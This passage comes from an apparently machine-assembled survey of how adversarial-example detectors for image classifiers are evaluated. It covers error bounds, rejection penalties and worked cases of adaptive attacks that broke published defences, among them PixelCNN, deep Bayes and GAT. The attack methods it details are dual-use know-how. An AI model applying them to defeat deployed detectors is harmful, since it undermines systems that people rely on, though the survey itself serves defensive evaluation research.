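- The classifier mislabels the clean image. The share of such images is the clean error, which is 1 minus the clean accuracy.
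- The detector refuses the clean image. This share is the false-positive rate (FPR).
- The classifier mislabels some permitted altered version and the detector accepts it. This share is at most the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of attacked images that the detector misses.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so:

R_det(f) ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error

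Tramèr applies this bound to a CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 with 95% clean accuracy, at most 20% false positives and at most 19% missed attacks. Its robust accuracy with detection is at least 1 − (5% + 20% + 19%), or 56%.

Tramèr calls the bound quite pessimistic because it can count the same image more than once, such as a clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector also rejects. If the three rates in the example are exact and the failures overlap completely, only 20% of the images are unsafe and the score is 80%. The published rates therefore only narrow the score to a range of 24 percentage points.

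The bound holds only if the false-negative rate is the rate under the worst permitted attack. Most papers measure the rate on a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats these measurements as approximations of the worst case. An attack designed to avoid the detector could raise the rate and invalidate the bound.

An AUC cannot replace the two detector rates, because it summarises all possible thresholds while a working detector uses one. Consider two invented detectors, both with an AUC of 0.95:

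- Detector A ranks 90% of attacked images as more suspicious than any clean image and cannot tell the other 10% from clean ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it misses 9.5% of attacks.
- Detector B ranks all attacked images above 90% of the clean ones but cannot tell them from the remaining 10%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it misses 50% of attacks.

With a classifier of 93% clean accuracy, the bound guarantees 78.5% for detector A and 38% for detector B. Choosing the best threshold for each detector would raise both guarantees to 83%, but even then an AUC alone is not enough to establish a guarantee. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 allows a guarantee of at most 68.5%. This is why Tramèr excluded detectors with only a reported AUC from his survey. The main results for EPS-AD and for the ImageNet flow classifiers of Mackowiak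 and colleagues are also AUCs, so they cannot be converted into guarantees either.

### A perfect rejector and a leaky detector

The following example is invented, but its clean accuracies are realistic for CIFAR-10. The generative classifier is about as accurate as the best flow model that Fetaya and colleagues tested. We assume that the false-negative rates hold for every permitted attack, and that without a detector the attacker could fool the conventional classifier on every image.

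| | Generative classifier with likelihood rejection | Conventional classifier with a separate detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84% | 93% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 10% |
| Guaranteed robust accuracy with detection | 79% | 78% |
| Highest value these rates allow | 84% | 90% |

The generative classifier rejects every successful attack and the separate detector misses one in ten, but the generative classifier's guarantee is only one point higher. Its perfect rejection adds ten points, and its lower clean accuracy takes away nine. The published rates are not enough to determine which system has the higher true score. Depending on how the failures overlap, the generative classifier could be six points ahead or eleven points behind.

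Nearly equal scores also do not make the systems interchangeable. Suppose that all the clean images they refuse are ones they would have labelled correctly. The generative classifier then gives wrong labels to 16% of clean images and to no attacked ones, and the conventional system to 7% of clean images and 10% of attacked ones. If a share a of all inputs are attacks, the two systems make equally many mistakes when

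16(1 − a) = 7(1 − a) + 10a

which gives a = 9/19, or about 47%. Below that share, the leaky detector produces fewer wrong labels. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as one on a clean image, the break-even share falls to about 8%. Carlini and colleagues make the same point in general terms: where attacks are very rare and the resulting errors cheap, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

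### What the deep Bayes detection rates leave out

Clean accuracy in the deep Bayes results depends largely on the task. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the fully generative models GFZ and GFY labelled fewer than 50% of clean images correctly, so even a perfect detector could not lift their robust accuracy with detection above 50%. Li and colleagues mention a conditional PixelCNN++ with much deeper networks that reached 72.4% clean accuracy.

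On CIFAR-binary, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the eight models that Li and colleagues compared had clean accuracies between 89.35% and 97.00%. The four generative models had the lowest accuracies, and GBZ, generally the most robust of them, was the least accurate. The paper's main text gives accuracies above 90% for the generative models, but the appendix gives 89.35% for GBZ.

Li and colleagues attacked only the 1,577 of 2,000 CIFAR-binary test images that all eight models labelled correctly. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) similarly compares several versions of a malware detector by attacking only the malicious files that every version detects at a given false-positive rate. This makes the comparison fairer, because attacking each version only on the files it detected itself would test the versions on different files.

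But a common set makes results harder to compare with those of other papers. It removes every clean error from the attack results, and adding one weak model to the comparison changes the test for all the others. It probably also makes the test easier, because images that one model mislabels are likely to be closer to the boundary between the classes, where smaller changes are enough to cause an error. GBZ labelled about 1,787 of the 2,000 images correctly, but at least 210 of those 1,787 were missing from the attack set because another model had mislabelled them.

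The false-positive rate is uncertain too, because Li and colleagues set their thresholds on training images. They also calculated detection rates only for attacks that had fooled the classifier, so these rates do not reflect how often an attack succeeds. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST with c = 10, the logit rule caught similar shares of the successful attacks on GFZ (25.3%) and GBZ (26.2%), but the attack fooled GFZ on 71.4% of images and GBZ on 18.5%. GFZ therefore mislabelled and accepted about 53% of all attacked images, compared with about 14% for GBZ.

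The same issue makes the conversion bound almost useless for a classifier that resists many attacks on its own. For GBZ on CIFAR-binary under PGD at ε = 0.1, the logit rule missed 83.0% of successful attacks, so the bound guarantees only 1 − (10.65% + 5% + 83.0%), or about 1%. But the attack fooled GBZ on only 32.6% of images, so the undetected success rate was about 27%. The attack failed or was detected on about 1,150 of the 1,577 attacked images.

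For all 2,000 images, robust accuracy with detection can only be estimated as a range, because nobody measured two of the quantities it depends on. It is 68% if the roughly 210 excluded images that GBZ labelled correctly would all have survived and the detector refuses none of the surviving images when they are clean. It is about 52.5% if none of the 210 would have survived and the detector refuses 100 of the surviving images (5% of the 2,000) when they are clean. Both values are for one attack that did not take the detector into account, so the worst case could be lower.

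### Curves instead of single thresholds

Carlini and colleagues recommend that developers of defences that can reject inputs plot how clean accuracy falls as the threshold becomes stricter. A single threshold reflects how the developer weighs false alarms against missed attacks, and other users may weigh them differently.

A curve would also allow a fairer comparison in the invented example. The conventional classifier has a nine-point lead in clean accuracy, and its owner could use that lead to run a stricter detector, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 14%. Both systems would then accept and correctly label at least 79% of clean images, and the remaining difference in missed attacks would reflect how well they resist attack. If the stricter threshold cut missed attacks from 10% to 1% or less, the conventional system would still guarantee at least 78%. The published rates cover only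 a single threshold, so they are not enough to determine whether missed attacks would fall that far.

In selective classification, researchers plot accuracy among accepted inputs against coverage and often summarise the curve by its area. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that this area favours models that are already accurate when they accept everything. A conventional classifier would therefore start ahead of a generative one, however well either one chose what to refuse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a 2024 summary by Traub and colleagues that multiplies accuracy by coverage to reduce a bias towards low coverage. That product is the share of all inputs that are accepted and labelled correctly, the same quantity as in Tramèr's clean risk.

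Reporting conventions are more settled for classifiers that never refuse. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes reporting robust accuracy beside clean accuracy as standard, and presents AutoAttack as more reliable than a single PGD setting. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) extends the practice to classifiers that abstain. It reports accuracy under AutoAttack with curves of accuracy and risk against coverage, and uses PGD with 20 and 100 steps to check attack strength. AutoAttack does not account for refusal rules, so its result alone does not give the robust risk with detection.

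To help standardise attacks, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) introduces AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same test conditions. This helps researchers avoid weak implementations, but the best attack on a classifier alone may not be the best once a detector is added.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a score closer to Tramèr's. The score is 1 minus the attacker's success rate on images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, where success means that the image is both mislabelled and accepted. Under an adaptive attack at a false-positive rate of 5%, the paper's detector scored 93.32% to 93.57% with a component called ATC, and 20.72% to 23.39% with only another component, RLT.

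The paper calls this score robust accuracy, but the score leaves out clean errors and refusals of clean images. If a detector scores 93.4% on this measure, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a classifier that has 93% clean accuracy, its robust accuracy with detection is at least 0.93 × 93.4% − 5%, or about 82%. Two papers could therefore report figures more than eleven points apart under nearly the same name.

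### What should refusing a harmless change cost?

Tramèr's measure counts refusing an image as an error only if the image is clean, so refusing it after even the slightest change carries no penalty. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) that such refusals can cause practical problems. For example, a person may have to step in if a self-driving car refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign.

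Chen and colleagues' main example is CCAT, which trains a classifier to have low confidence on adversarial examples and refuses low-confidence inputs. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT refused 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. But for 99.30% of the test images, they found a change of at most 0.02 that made CCAT refuse the image.

They propose a rejection loss ℓ(r) between 0 and 1, which depends on the size r of the change. It is highest for clean images and never increases as r grows. They use two versions:

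- **Step loss:** ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise. Refusing a change smaller than a fixed fraction α₀ of the budget is as bad as a wrong label.
- **Ramp loss:** ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ. The cost falls gradually to zero at the full budget. With t = 2, refusing a change of half the budget costs 0.25.

The total robust loss assumes that the attacker picks whichever change does the most damage:

L(f) = E[ max over d(x, x′) ≤ ε of c(x′) ]

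Here c(x′) is 1 if the defence accepts and mislabels x′, ℓ(d(x, x′)) if it refuses x′, and 0 if it labels x′ correctly. With the step loss at α₀ = 0, the only refusals with a nonzero loss are those of clean images, and L equals the robust risk with detection. If every refusal had a loss of 1, L would be the ordinary robust error of a classifier that cannot refuse.

Chen and colleagues also explain how refusal can help even when it carries a penalty. Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most ε, every image lies at least 0.75ε from the boundary where the classifier's label changes, and the defence refuses anything within 0.25ε of that boundary. The defence then labels every image changed by up to 0.5ε correctly. A larger change can cross the boundary by at most 0.25ε, which is still inside the refusal zone, so it can cause a refusal but not a wrong label.

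Their own defence, CPR, approximates this rule by running PGD from each input to search for a small further change that alters the label, and refusing the input if it finds one. The table gives the total robust loss (lower is better) at budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds on held-out images to refuse 1% of correctly labelled clean images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10, and ran a combination of adaptive attacks on 1,000 test images.

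| Defence | MNIST, step α₀ = 0 | MNIST, step α₀ = 0.05 | MNIST, ramp t = 2 | CIFAR-10, step α₀ = 0 | CIFAR-10, step α₀ = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, ramp t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, refusing low confidence | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

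The penalty for refusal can change the ranking. On MNIST, CPR has less than half the loss of simple confidence-based refusal under the step losses, but a higher loss under the ramp, because it tends to refuse large changes that the other defence labels correctly. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a curve that gives, for each α between 0 and 1, the robust error when refusals of changes up to αε count as errors and refusals of larger changes do not. Users can calculate the total loss for their own refusal penalty from this curve. For a ramp with t = 1, this loss is the curve's average height.

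The CIFAR-10 step losses should be interpreted with some caution, because 5% of the 8/255 budget is 0.4/255, less than half the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. A system that receives ordinary image files would never encounter a change that small. On MNIST, 5% of the budget is almost four brightness steps, so CCAT's loss of 0.926 there is stronger evidence of a practical problem.

The total robust loss also measures the worst change, not a typical one. CCAT's 99.30% means that an attacker can find a tiny change that triggers a refusal for almost every image, not that CCAT refuses almost every image with a little noise. Someone who wants to disable a system would exploit this weakness. To estimate how often compression or a poor camera causes refusals, a developer would need to test those changes directly. Carlini and colleagues distinguish settings where refusing noisy inputs is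 acceptable from settings where the system must still classify them.

None of the defences in the table uses a generative model, but the question matters for both families. Tramèr's measure does not penalise the PixelCNN detector of Song and colleagues for flagging random noise that the classifier could classify correctly. Under a total robust loss that penalises such refusals, a detector sensitive to every small drop in likelihood could score worse than one that misses a few attacks.

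## Attacks that target classifier and detector together

Robust accuracy with detection depends on the worst permitted change to each image, but researchers can test only the changes their attacks find. An attack that ignores the detector may miss changes that would get past it. To defeat a defence that can reject images, an attacker must make the classifier give a wrong label and the detector accept the image, all within a single perturbation budget.

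### Why a weighted sum can fail

The usual method adds the two goals together. Let L(x′) be a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. Let g(x′) be the detector's suspicion score minus its threshold, so that the detector accepts x′ when g(x′) is below zero. Within the budget, the attack minimises

L(x′) + λ g(x′)

The weight λ sets the importance of fooling the detector relative to fooling the classifier. Carlini and Wagner used this kind of combined loss against detectors in 2017.

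*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) explains why running projected gradient descent (PGD) on a sum of the classifier and detector losses, weighted by λ, is unreliable. When there is only a classifier to fool, PGD has one loss to optimise and can enforce the perturbation budget by clipping. A detector adds a second goal, which clipping cannot enforce. The search may then push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label, or fool the classifier by a wide margin while the detector still flags the input. The paper calls this perturbation waste, because the surplus uses up budget that the other goal needed. Some values of λ would avoid it, but the attacker doesn't know them in advance, and a value that suits the start of the search may not suit the end.

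The range of useful values of λ can be narrow when the two goals conflict. In an invented example with two pixels, suppose the image moves most quickly towards a wrong label along (1, 0) and most quickly towards acceptance along (−0.8, 0.6). These directions both have length 1 and are largely opposed. The weighted sum moves the image along (1 − 0.8λ, 0.6λ). For a small step, progress is proportional to 1 − 0.8λ towards the wrong label and to λ − 0.8 towards acceptance, so both goals advance only when λ is between 0.8 and 1.25. If the detector's gradient became ten times longer during the search, the range would shift to between 0.08 and 0.125, and a λ of 1 would move the image away from the wrong label.

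Yin and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they tested GAT, which uses one adversarially trained detector per class. Their first combined attack treated refusal as an extra class that the image had to avoid. The search tended to stall, with the largest wrong-class logit switching between positive and negative while the detectors' scores stayed low enough for the image to be refused. If they had stopped there, the failed search would have looked like evidence that GAT was robust.

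### Alternating and orthogonal steps

One remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time. Each step lowers L if the classifier does not yet give the wrong label the attacker wants, and lowers g if it does. The attack uses none of its budget on a goal it has already reached. Yin and colleagues had switched to much the same rule after their first attack stalled.

Alternating steps can still undo each other if the gradients point in opposite directions. Orthogonal projected gradient descent therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. While the label is still correct, the attack moves the image against the direction

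d = ∇L − ( ∇L·∇g / ‖∇g‖² ) ∇g

This is the gradient of L without its component along the gradient of g. Once the classifier gives the wrong label, the attack instead uses the gradient of g without its component along the gradient of L. In the two-pixel example, the direction towards the wrong label, (1, 0), becomes (0.36, 0.48). Moving in this direction makes slower progress towards the wrong label but, for a small enough step, leaves the detector's score unchanged. If the two gradients were exactly opposed, nothing would remain after the subtraction, so the method works only if there is some direction in which the goals do not conflict. An image with thousands of pixel values usually has many such directions.

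Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four published detectors. They chose a wrong class at random for each image and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier predicted that class and the detector accepted the image. The table shows success rates for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | What it examines | Success rate in the original paper | Selective | Orthogonal |
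|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of weaknesses planted in the classifier on purpose | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | The classifier's hidden activations | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second classifier | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

At the more usual budget of about 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded on every image against all four detectors. At the smaller budget, it was much weaker than the selective attack against Dense Layer Analysis. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly, since the right attack depends on the defence. None of these detectors uses a generative model, so the results are stronger evidence about the original evaluations than about likelihoods.

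### Matching features and averaging over randomness

A different approach avoids the detector's score altogether. The attacker picks a clean image x_t from another class and alters x until some internal layer φ of the network responds to it as it does to x_t:

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_t)‖² within the budget

If the match is close, anything the defence computes from φ, whether a label or a suspicion score, will be close to its value for a genuine image. The attacker needs no λ because a single goal covers both the label and the score.

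In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used feature matching to break a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how the logits shift. The detector could recognise images from PGD, which tends to produce unusually confident mistakes, and from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which produces images unusually close to the boundary between classes. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image to match the logits of a clean image from another class, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the altered images with one source of noise and 10% with ten.

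An attacker could probably use the same method against SDIM-logit, which takes only an ordinary network's logits as input. But Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work poorly against adversarially trained networks, whose logits are harder to imitate.

The detector's noise made its score vary between runs, so an image that passed once could fail the next time. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n random draws rᵢ before each step:

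∇ₓ E[ L(x, r) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(x, rᵢ)

With this addition, the detection rate fell to 0%. Averaging helps only if the attack optimizes the right objective. The detector's developers had already combined EOT with ordinary PGD, but that attack had little success because it still produced overconfident mistakes.

The attacker also has to average gradients at every step. Tramèr and colleagues criticise the evaluation of another random defence for averaging the finished results of several weak attacks, since combining failed attacks is unlikely to produce a good one. Against ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, averaging 40 gradients per step lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35% to 15%.

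Some defences contain steps with no useful gradient, such as ME-Net's reconstruction. An attacker can use BPDA, which runs the real step to compute the output but substitutes a simple, similar function to compute the gradient. If no good substitute exists, the attacker can use a method that needs no gradient, such as SPSA or the boundary attack that defeated the flow models on CIFAR-10.

### The PixelCNN detector against an informed attacker

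Optimising a simple weighted sum of the classifier and detector objectives was enough to defeat Song and colleagues' PixelCNN detector. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) first reproduced the original finding. Its PixelCNN averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. A threshold of 4.68 rejected 1% of clean images and caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples that PGD produced at 8/255 when attacking only the classifier.

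They then added the PixelCNN's negative log-likelihood, multiplied by λ, to the attack's loss and ran PGD on the sum. At the same threshold, the detector caught 0% of the new adversarial examples. The classifier still mislabelled these images, and the PixelCNN gave them higher likelihoods than it gave the clean images they came from.

The attacker did not need to raise the likelihood, because an average image can become far less likely and still pass. The threshold is 1.66 bits per dimension above the average for clean images, or about 5,100 bits over a whole image. A second threshold to reject suspiciously high likelihoods would probably not have helped much, because an attacker who can raise the likelihood can also stop at an ordinary value.

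The result also counts against Song and colleagues' argument from independent parameters, because fooling the classifier and evading the detector did not conflict enough to stop even the simplest combined attack. The 99.7% detection rate against uninformed attacks shows that PGD happened to find unlikely images when its loss did not penalise them. Likely adversarial images existed within the same budget, so the rate does not support the off-manifold conjecture.

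Uesato and colleagues also attacked PixelDefend's repair step. The version they attacked raises an image's likelihood by gradient descent, using a PixelCNN that treats pixel values as continuous. With this repair step, the classifier kept 75% accuracy against attacks built on the unprotected classifier. SPSA lowered this to about 10%. It needs only the system's outputs, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that had stopped Song and colleagues.

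Uesato and colleagues use the term "obscurity" for the gap between measured and true risk. For PixelDefend it was at least about 65 percentage points. They warn that their implementation may differ in detail from the original. They also warn that a longer search might find more adversarial examples, since each attempt runs the slow repair step many times.

### The joint attack in the deep Bayes appendix

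Li and colleagues tested deep Bayes against an attacker who knew about both its detector and its random hidden codes. The attack uses PGD to minimise

Σₖ log pₖ(y|x′) + λ max( 0, Φ(x′, y) − δ )

The first term lowers the probability of the correct label y, summed over K draws of the codes. In the second term, Φ is the score that the rejection rule uses and δ is its threshold. This term is zero whenever the detector would accept the image, so lowering the score further has no benefit. The two terms can still conflict while the image's score is above δ.

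The table gives the results for GBZ on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, with the logit rule as the detector. The detection rate is the share of successful attacks that the detector flags. Li and colleagues do not report the last column, which is calculated here as (1 − accuracy) × (1 − detection rate).

| Attack | Accuracy | Logit detection | Mislabelled and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from the main experiments | 57.4% | 66.3% | 14% |
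| Allowing for randomness, λ = 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| λ = 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| λ = 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| λ = 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

As λ rises, detection falls but accuracy recovers, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that the attack cannot break the classifier and the detector at the same time. However, an attack succeeds only if the image is both mislabelled and accepted. At λ = 1 this happens for about 22% of images, about 1.5 times the share under the attack in the main experiments. The system resisted most attacks, but it was weaker than the main results suggested.

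An attacker could do better by choosing λ separately for each image. Someone who knows the whole system can run the attack at all four settings and submit whichever altered image gets through. This succeeds on every image where λ = 1 alone would, so the combined rate is at least the 22% achieved at that setting. It could be as high as 53%, the sum of the four rates, if each setting succeeded on different images. The published averages do not show how much the successes overlap.

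The decline at λ = 10 seems to have occurred because the attack used too much of its perturbation on getting images accepted, and GBZ still labelled 90.5% of them correctly. The trade-off may therefore reflect the attack's weighted sum as much as the defence. The printed formula may also weaken the attack, because its detection term uses the correct label y. For the logit rule, lowering that term makes the image more likely under its correct label, whereas an attacker would want to make it more likely under the wrong one. The code may differ from the formula, so this is only a possible explanation.

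The 22% figure may be wrong. At λ = 1, GBZ has exactly the same accuracy and detection rate as GBY, another of the generative models, but the two differ at every other setting, so one model's numbers may have been copied from the other's by mistake. Without the λ = 1 result, the highest rate for GBZ would be about 17%, at λ = 0.1, which is still above the 14% from the main experiments.

The conclusion is harder to defend for photographs. Li and colleagues ran the same attack at a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-binary, where the task is to tell aeroplanes from frogs. GBZ's accuracy was about 60% and GBY's about 30%, while the logit rule's detection rates were about 6% and 1%. GBZ therefore mislabelled and accepted roughly a third of the attacked images, and GBY more than two thirds. Changing λ from 0.1 to 10,000 made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack kept finding the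 same "hole", a region near the data to which the model wrongly gives a high density. If so, the detector failed because its model was inaccurate, and no threshold on the same likelihood would have fixed it.

### How Tramèr and colleagues broke deep Bayes

Tramèr and colleagues included deep Bayes in a study of thirteen published defences. Developers had already tested nearly all of these defences against some adaptive attack, but all thirteen were weaker than claimed. The version of deep Bayes they attacked was GBZ with KL detection, which they regarded as the best-performing one. KL detection rejects an image when the classifier's label probabilities are unusual for the class it predicts. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where GBZ works on features from the VGG16 network.

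One of the original results had already looked suspicious, because the attacks had not reduced accuracy on MNIST to zero even with a budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every digit into the same grey, so the attacks were evidently missing adversarial examples that had to exist.

The study describes the failed attempts as well as the successful ones:

1. More PGD steps and more random codes made little difference.
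2. Random changes to the images, repeated a few thousand times, brought accuracy on MNIST below 50%. The changes themselves were not the cause. GBZ's likelihood estimates vary so much between draws of the codes that it mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time.
3. The next attack targeted a single part of the likelihood and averaged over 100 codes instead of 10. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. KL detection caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack took no account of it.
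4. Minimising the KL score directly was slow and did not work.
5. Matching the label outputs that GBZ computes from its hidden codes to those for a clean image of another class fooled classifier and detector together on CIFAR-10 in 99% of cases.
6. Matching the VGG16 features of a clean image from another class succeeded in 100% of cases.

The random errors in the second attempt are themselves a weakness. If an unaltered image has a 5% chance of being mislabelled each time, and the draws are independent, someone who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one error. Using more codes per image would reduce the variation but slow each classification.

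The third attempt shows how GBZ chooses its labels. GBZ scores each class by combining four quantities: how well the code reproduces the image, how well the code predicts the class, how probable the code is in general, and how likely the encoder is to produce it. Tramèr and colleagues found that only the second differed much between classes. The label therefore depended mainly on a network that predicts the class from the code, much as in a discriminative classifier, and hardly at all on how well the model could reproduce the image.

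This weakens the argument that using one model for both classification and detection makes a generative classifier hard to fool. Deep Bayes computes the label and the likelihood from the same p(x, y), but if different parts of p(x, y) determine them, an attacker may be able to change the label while barely changing the likelihood. The low detection rates on CIFAR-binary fit this explanation, though Tramèr and colleagues did not test that task.

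On MNIST, the best adversarial examples each succeeded about 90% of the time, because GBZ's random codes sometimes made the attack fail. To check that this randomness caused the failures, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed, which did not affect the model's accuracy. PGD on the class-prediction part then succeeded on every image, provided that it stopped as soon as the current image also passed the detector.

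All of these tests used KL detection, which does not depend on how likely the image is. On CIFAR-10, the result should also extend to the likelihood rules, because GBZ's only input there is the VGG16 features. If an altered image had exactly the same features as a clean one, GBZ would compute the same likelihoods for both, apart from random variation, and the marginal and logit rules would treat them alike. The attacker could choose a clean image that both rules accept. In practice the features match only approximately, and Tramèr and colleagues did not measure how much the remaining difference affects the likelihoods.

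The argument does not work for MNIST, because GBZ models the pixels themselves. An altered 4 that GBZ labels as a 9 may have normal label probabilities and still be a very unlikely image. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the marginal or logit rule on MNIST, so their 100% does not measure how well either rule works there. The best available figure for the logit rule remains the 22% from Li and colleagues' own attack. A budget of 0.3 allows every change that 0.2 does, so an attacker can do at least that well at 0.3.

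### Fooling one GAT detector instead of all of them

The same study covers GAT under its earlier name, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to withstand attack because its design was simple, its networks showed no sign of gradient masking, and Yin and colleagues had tested it with an attack designed for it. However, that attack used a flawed loss function.

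In integrated detection, only the detector for the predicted label can reject the image, but Yin and colleagues' attack raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. Suppose the classifier labels an altered frog as a cat, but the dog detector has the highest of these scores. The attack will then use its budget to raise the dog score, while the cat detector still rejects the image.

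Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class t in advance. Their attack first alters the image until the classifier ranks t first by a small margin κ, then raises only the score of detector t. Increasing the classifier's confidence further would not help, because the defence does not use it. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. At a budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% under the original attack to 11%.

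The original attack on the generative version, in which the detectors also choose the label, had a related problem. It raised the highest score of any wrong class, but it could do so by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the label unchanged. The new attack raises the target class's score relative to the highest other score until the target becomes the predicted label, then raises it further so that the detectors accept the input. This reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

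The two versions are 26 points apart even though they use the same kind of detector. In the integrated version, the ordinary classifier is easy to fool, so the attacker mainly has to get past detector t. In the generative version, the attacker must also make the target class score higher than the correct class. Letting the detectors choose the label therefore makes an attack harder, though it lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

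GAT's training may also explain part of its remaining weakness. Each class's detector is trained on altered images from other classes only, so an attacker can lower the correct class's score as well as raise the target's. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training every detector on altered versions of every image, which might make the defence more robust.

They consider their figures close to GAT's real robustness, though they have no proof. Doubling the steps and restarting the search ten times reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point. GAT kept some robustness under an attack designed for it, while the PixelCNN detector caught none of the adversarial examples in its test. A likely reason is that only GAT's training includes attacks.

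### Recent tests of diffusion-based defences

EPS-AD, the detector based on diffusion gradients, has near-perfect results, but they come from attacks on the classifier alone. Recent work on related systems is a reason to treat these results with caution, though it does not show how EPS-AD would perform against an attacker who knows about the detector.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) examines detectors that tell AI-generated pictures from real ones by passing each picture through a diffusion model and classifying the resulting features. The attack treats the diffusion model and the classifier as one differentiable function and uses its gradient to find a small ℓ∞ change that produces the wrong verdict. The detectors were highly vulnerable to an attacker with full knowledge of both parts. This attacker had an easier task than one facing EPS-AD, because there was only one decision to change,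 but the experiments still show that a diffusion model inside a detector need not prevent a gradient-based attack.

*FlowPure* (2025) uses a continuous normalizing flow both to clean images before classification and to detect attacks. Its detection tests assume an attacker who is unaware of the flow. In separate tests of the cleaning step, the attacker knows the whole system and uses either BPDA's approximate gradients or a stronger attack with exact gradients of a substitute for the cleaning process. A version of FlowPure trained with Gaussian noise did best under the stronger attack, ahead of the diffusion-based cleaning methods tested, but no method was robust enough for practical use. The tests with a fully informed attacker measure whether images are classified correctly after cleaning, so they do not measure how many attacks the detector would have missed.

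The choice of λ does not always matter much. In *A Few Large Shifts*, which recently tested a detector without a generative model, the robust accuracy of the detector alone varied by less than three percentage points when the joint attack used a λ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The paper also checks for gradient masking with an attack that uses no gradients. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends such checks for detectors in general, including attacking each one directly, confirming that the changes stay within the budget, and reporting how often the attack fools the classifier, so that a weak attack is not mistaken for a strong detector.

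EPS-AD seems open to this kind of test. Its 20 passes through the diffusion model on CIFAR-10 are independent of one another, unlike the steps of PixelDefend's repair, so an attacker does not have to backpropagate through a long chain. The attacker could average over several draws of the noise and either add the detection score to the loss or match the averaged gradients of a natural image from another class. With ten draws per step, a 100-step attack would need 20,000 forward passes and 20,000 backward passes per image. That is a lot of compute for a large test set but feasible for a few hundred images.

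## How a claim about detection implies a claim about classification

Designing an attack for each new detector takes skill and time, and most detectors come without a convincing one. Tramèr offers a quicker check in a paper published in 2021 and presented at ICML in 2022. He proves that anyone can turn a detector robust to changes of size ε into a classifier that never refuses an input and is robust to changes of size ε/2. Researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors, so claims about detectors can be checked against results for classifiers.

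Tramèr begins with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is an ordinary classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Defence B may refuse inputs and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, meaning that for 90% of images it labels the clean image correctly and never accepts a version altered within that budget under a wrong label. Apart from computing time, the two claims are equally strong. Most researchers would have doubted defence A, because the best classifier of the time reached about 79% at 4/255. They would have been less suspicious of defence B, because people tend to assume that detection is easier.

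### From a detector to a classifier

Let f be the detector and x̂ an input that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2. The constructed classifier works as follows:

1. It runs f on x̂. If f accepts the input, the classifier returns f's label.
2. If f refuses, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and returns the label f gives to that input.
3. If there is no such input, it returns a random label.

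To see why this works, take a clean image x with label y on which the detector is robust at distance ε. The search cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

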